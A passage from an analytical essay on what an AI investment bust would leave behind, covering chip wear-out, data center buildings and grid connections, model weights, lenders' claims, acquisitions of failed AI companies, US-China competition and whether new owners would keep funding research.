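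If chips wear out on this schedule, the 100 units in the previous section's halving scenario would grow to 128 in 2027, 156 in 2028 and only 162 in 2029. If owners scrapped nothing, they would have about 260.

These results are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips delivered by five large designers and does not subtract retired chips, although Epoch AI thinks few have been retired so far. Most of the estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low.

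Fiber hardly needed replacing. The world's stock was growing by 30% a year before the bust. Even if owners had retired 1% of it a year, purchases would have had to fall by about 96% before the stock shrank, but American telecom capex fell by 52%.

In the first year of a bust, AI computing could survive a cut nearly as deep as fiber could, but the two would differ later, as the chips wore out. If nobody bought a chip after 2026 and each one lasted three years, the stock would fall to 63 units by the end of 2028 and to nothing a year later. With six-year chips, 88 units would still be running at the end of 2030, but the last would stop in 2032. An AI bust would leave a useful surplus, which someone would have to use within a few years.

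### What outlasts the chips

Buildings are the closest thing AI has to telecom's buried conduits, because a later owner can put new equipment in them. But Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a rack of AI chips can draw well over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for an ordinary server rack, and increasingly needs liquid cooling. An AI building could house ordinary servers, but much of its expensive power and cooling capacity would be wasted. Future AI chips may also need more power and cooling than the building can provide.

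Suppose demand disappears three years after a $41 billion campus opens. The building and power supply cost $13 billion and, with a 20-year life, would still be worth about $11 billion on paper. The chips cost the other $28 billion and would be worth $14 billion with a six-year life, or nothing with a three-year life. The whole campus would be worth either 61% or 27% of what it cost, before any discount for a forced sale.

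Feeley thinks most of the value creditors can recover will be in sites that already have power and in the right to connect to the grid. This seems right as long as power is what holds up new data centers. The connection is only 5% of the campus's cost, but a buyer may be paying to avoid years of waiting. If the bust came from weak demand for AI, fewer buyers would care about the wait.

Much of the equipment that supplies power to data centers belongs to utilities, which expect to invest $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, not all of it for AI. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, interviewed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, says that if many data centers closed, much of the local equipment would probably be unnecessary. Long-distance lines would be useful to other customers, and power plants might be. Households could be left paying for the unneeded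 equipment through their bills. Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special rates for very large customers, and some are working on exit fees for data centers that leave early.

Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, so what happens to them after a bust depends mainly on who is allowed to use them. Ornn found 18 to 22 companies serving each of several popular open models, whose weights anyone can download. Those models would remain available even if their developers failed. A closed model might disappear from the market if its developer failed and no buyer wanted to run it.

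Published methods are the safest asset, since every surviving laboratory already has them. Unpublished methods are mostly in the heads and files of the people who use them, and may be lost if those people leave the field. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, according to 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), an analysis of 914 AI companies. In later busts more people stayed. Among founders of Chinese large language model companies, 22% came from companies in the previous wave of AI investment, most often in computer vision.

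### Who holds the claims

When a neocloud fails, lenders with a claim on its chips come before its other creditors and its shareholders. They can sell the chips or rent them out. A $5 billion loan that Elon Musk's xAI took out in 2025 lets the lenders take over Colossus, the company's cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they are repaid.

McNulty doubts that lenders would want to seize the chips. A cluster this large breaks down constantly, and its value depends on engineers who know its faults and could leave when the company fails. A lender that did so might therefore need to hire the same team or find a cloud company to run the cluster. A third party could own the building and have a separate claim for unpaid rent.

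If a company that owns only a data center fails, its shareholders lose their stake first and its lenders may take the building, but the chips inside often belong to the tenant. In the Hyperion venture described earlier, the bonds pay for the building and power supply, and Meta's guarantee protects the value of the campus, so lenders depend more on Meta's finances than on the price of used chips.

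If an AI developer failed, its creditors might get hardly any hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If either failed, the cloud companies would keep the chips but lose one of their largest customers. Creditors could sell the weights, the software and the brand, but the researchers would be free to work elsewhere.

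The most likely buyers are companies that can borrow without relying on AI income. Musk said in October 2026 that debt markets had almost entirely closed to data-center companies without substantial revenue from other businesses, and predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had just borrowed $40 billion for chips. Musk is not a neutral forecaster, because he would benefit if competitors sold cheaply, but the fall in neoclouds' bond prices that autumn is consistent with his forecast.

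### How failed AI companies have ended

Most companies in the 914-company database that no longer operate independently became part of another company. Buyers absorbed 60% of the 25 companies that exited by 2009, 83% of the 35 that exited in the 2010s, 77% of the 31 from 2020 to 2022 and 70% of the 97 since then. They also absorbed all six frontier model laboratories that exited.

These figures probably make failure look less destructive than it is. The database counts exits, so it groups successful companies that sold for a high price with companies that were nearly bankrupt. It also draws on industry rankings, stock exchange listings and lists of dead companies, which are likely to miss small firms that closed unnoticed. A buyer may also keep little of the company it acquires.

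In 1995 a finance company bought the assets of Symbolics, the bankrupt maker of Lisp machines, for about $535,000. Since 2024 large companies have often instead paid a startup for a license to its technology and hired its founders, without buying the rest of the company. Microsoft paid about $650 million for such a deal with Inflection. Nvidia made three in the year to August 2026, worth about $26.9 billion in total, of which $20 billion went to the chip designer Groq and $6 billion to the AI developer Poolside. Payments this large show that some of these companies were not in distress.

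In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion for a license from Character.ai, a chatbot company, and rehired its founder Noam Shazeer, who then helped lead development of Google's Gemini models. Character.ai kept running its chatbots but filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to Character.ai's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Character.ai had over $50 million of debt and planned an auction with Disney's offer as the minimum bid, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

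Disney's offer is less than 1% of what Google paid, though the two bought different things. The low offer suggests that a developer's technology is worth little once its best researchers have left. Character.ai also faced lawsuits from families who blamed it for harm to their children, which must have put off some buyers, so a developer without those problems would probably sell for more.

### Who might gain

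One hopeful view is that a bust would help the AI developers that survived it. Cloud companies build for the demand they expect years ahead, so if demand fell short, they would have too many chips and would have to cut rental prices. Developers spend much of their money on computing power, so this would lower their costs.

A bust could free a large number of chips. Epoch AI's middle estimates imply that the five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million at about the same time. If all the other users gave up a third of theirs, they would free about 3 million, or 1.7 times as much as OpenAI was using. These chips would be spread across many places, which would be a bigger problem for one huge training run than for experiments or serving customers.

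But developers with long contracts would not get lower rents at once. CoreWeave says some of its contracts last longer than the period over which it depreciates the chips. A new company with cash and no contracts would gain more from a fall in rents than a developer that had signed at the peak.

Even so, Kshirsagar doesn't expect newcomers to gain much, because three-year-old chips wouldn't let them compete with giants that can afford the latest ones. This argument is persuasive for training the best models but less so for serving customers. Ornn calculates that an A100 in constant use can run one open model for $0.12 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with $0.27 on an H100. The two measurements come from different setups, and the A100 has no such advantage on another model that Ornn tested. Old chips could still support many small AI services that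 don't need the best model.

A bust is also expected to leave a few rich companies with most of the industry. Something similar happened with self-driving cars. In 2025 dollars, companies in the 914-company database raised $11.1 billion for them in 2021, only $1.7 billion in 2023, and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. The best-funded company received 23% of the money from 2016 to 2021. From 2024 to 2026, Waymo, which Alphabet controls, received 68%. Investors had seen which cars worked and backed the leader. The same could happen among AI developers, especially because those that own their data centers would be buying from those that don't.

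Lenders and governments could also end up with more of the assets than they wanted. Lenders have a strong reason to wait when everybody else is selling, since a chip that is earning rent may be worth more than its price at auction. But chips age fast, so they lose value while lenders wait. Odlyzko told the Bulletin that the Federal Reserve would probably put large amounts of cash into the financial system, as it did after 2008. That would help lenders hold on to their claims without necessarily making the government an owner.

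Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China would gain from a crash. American companies would raise prices and turn to defense contracts, leaving much of the world to cheaper Chinese models. China would suffer less because its AI companies get money from the state as well as private investors, and focus more on practical uses.

Part of this argument depends on the article's claim in December 2025 that large language models were reaching a performance plateau. That claim has not held up, because the models improved faster during 2026 than before, as the time horizons in the previous section show. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's combined index of AI capabilities, above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If a bust came while American models were still pulling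 ahead, customers would have a better reason to keep paying for them.

The rest of the argument doesn't depend on a plateau, because heavy debts could force American companies to raise prices even if their models were excellent. Chinese developers might then win many customers without having the best models. Building the best models would be harder for them. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. If American capacity stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need nearly three years to catch up. Buying surplus American chips would be faster, but the American government could forbid it.

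Researchers may move between countries more easily than chips. The share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46% to 34%, according to a Carnegie Endowment study that 虎嗅网 cites. A bust that put many American researchers out of work could speed up this shift, though most would presumably look for work at home first.

### Whether new owners would pay for research

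The same chips can train a new model or serve an old one, so a change of owner could slow AI development without reducing installed capacity. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for R&D in 2025. If a new owner cut that share to a quarter, R&D computing power would halve while every chip kept running. If total capacity instead fell by a quarter but the owner raised the R&D share to two-thirds, R&D would have as much computing power as before.

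Lenders would have little reason to care whether their tenants did research or served customers. They would want reliable rent, which a developer training its next model might provide. But serving customers brings in cash sooner, so lenders in a hurry might favor tenants who mainly did that.

A large technology company would have more reason to continue the research, because a better model could help its other products. In the Inflection and Character.ai deals, Microsoft and Google paid for researchers and did not take over most of the existing business. But those deals happened in a boom, when companies were competing fiercely for talent. After a bust, with fewer competitors, an owner might decide to release new models less often.

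Colossus shows that a new user can put chips to more ambitious work without buying them. SpaceX owns Colossus and develops its own models, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, the original site. Outsiders can't tell whether this has produced more research because they can't see how Anthropic divides its capacity. The same lack of information would make it hard to judge an AI bust as it happened. Chip sales and rents would quickly reveal a fall in spending, but if developers moved chips from research to serving customers, AI use could keep growing and prices could keep falling for a year or more before anyone noticed that the best models had stopped improving.
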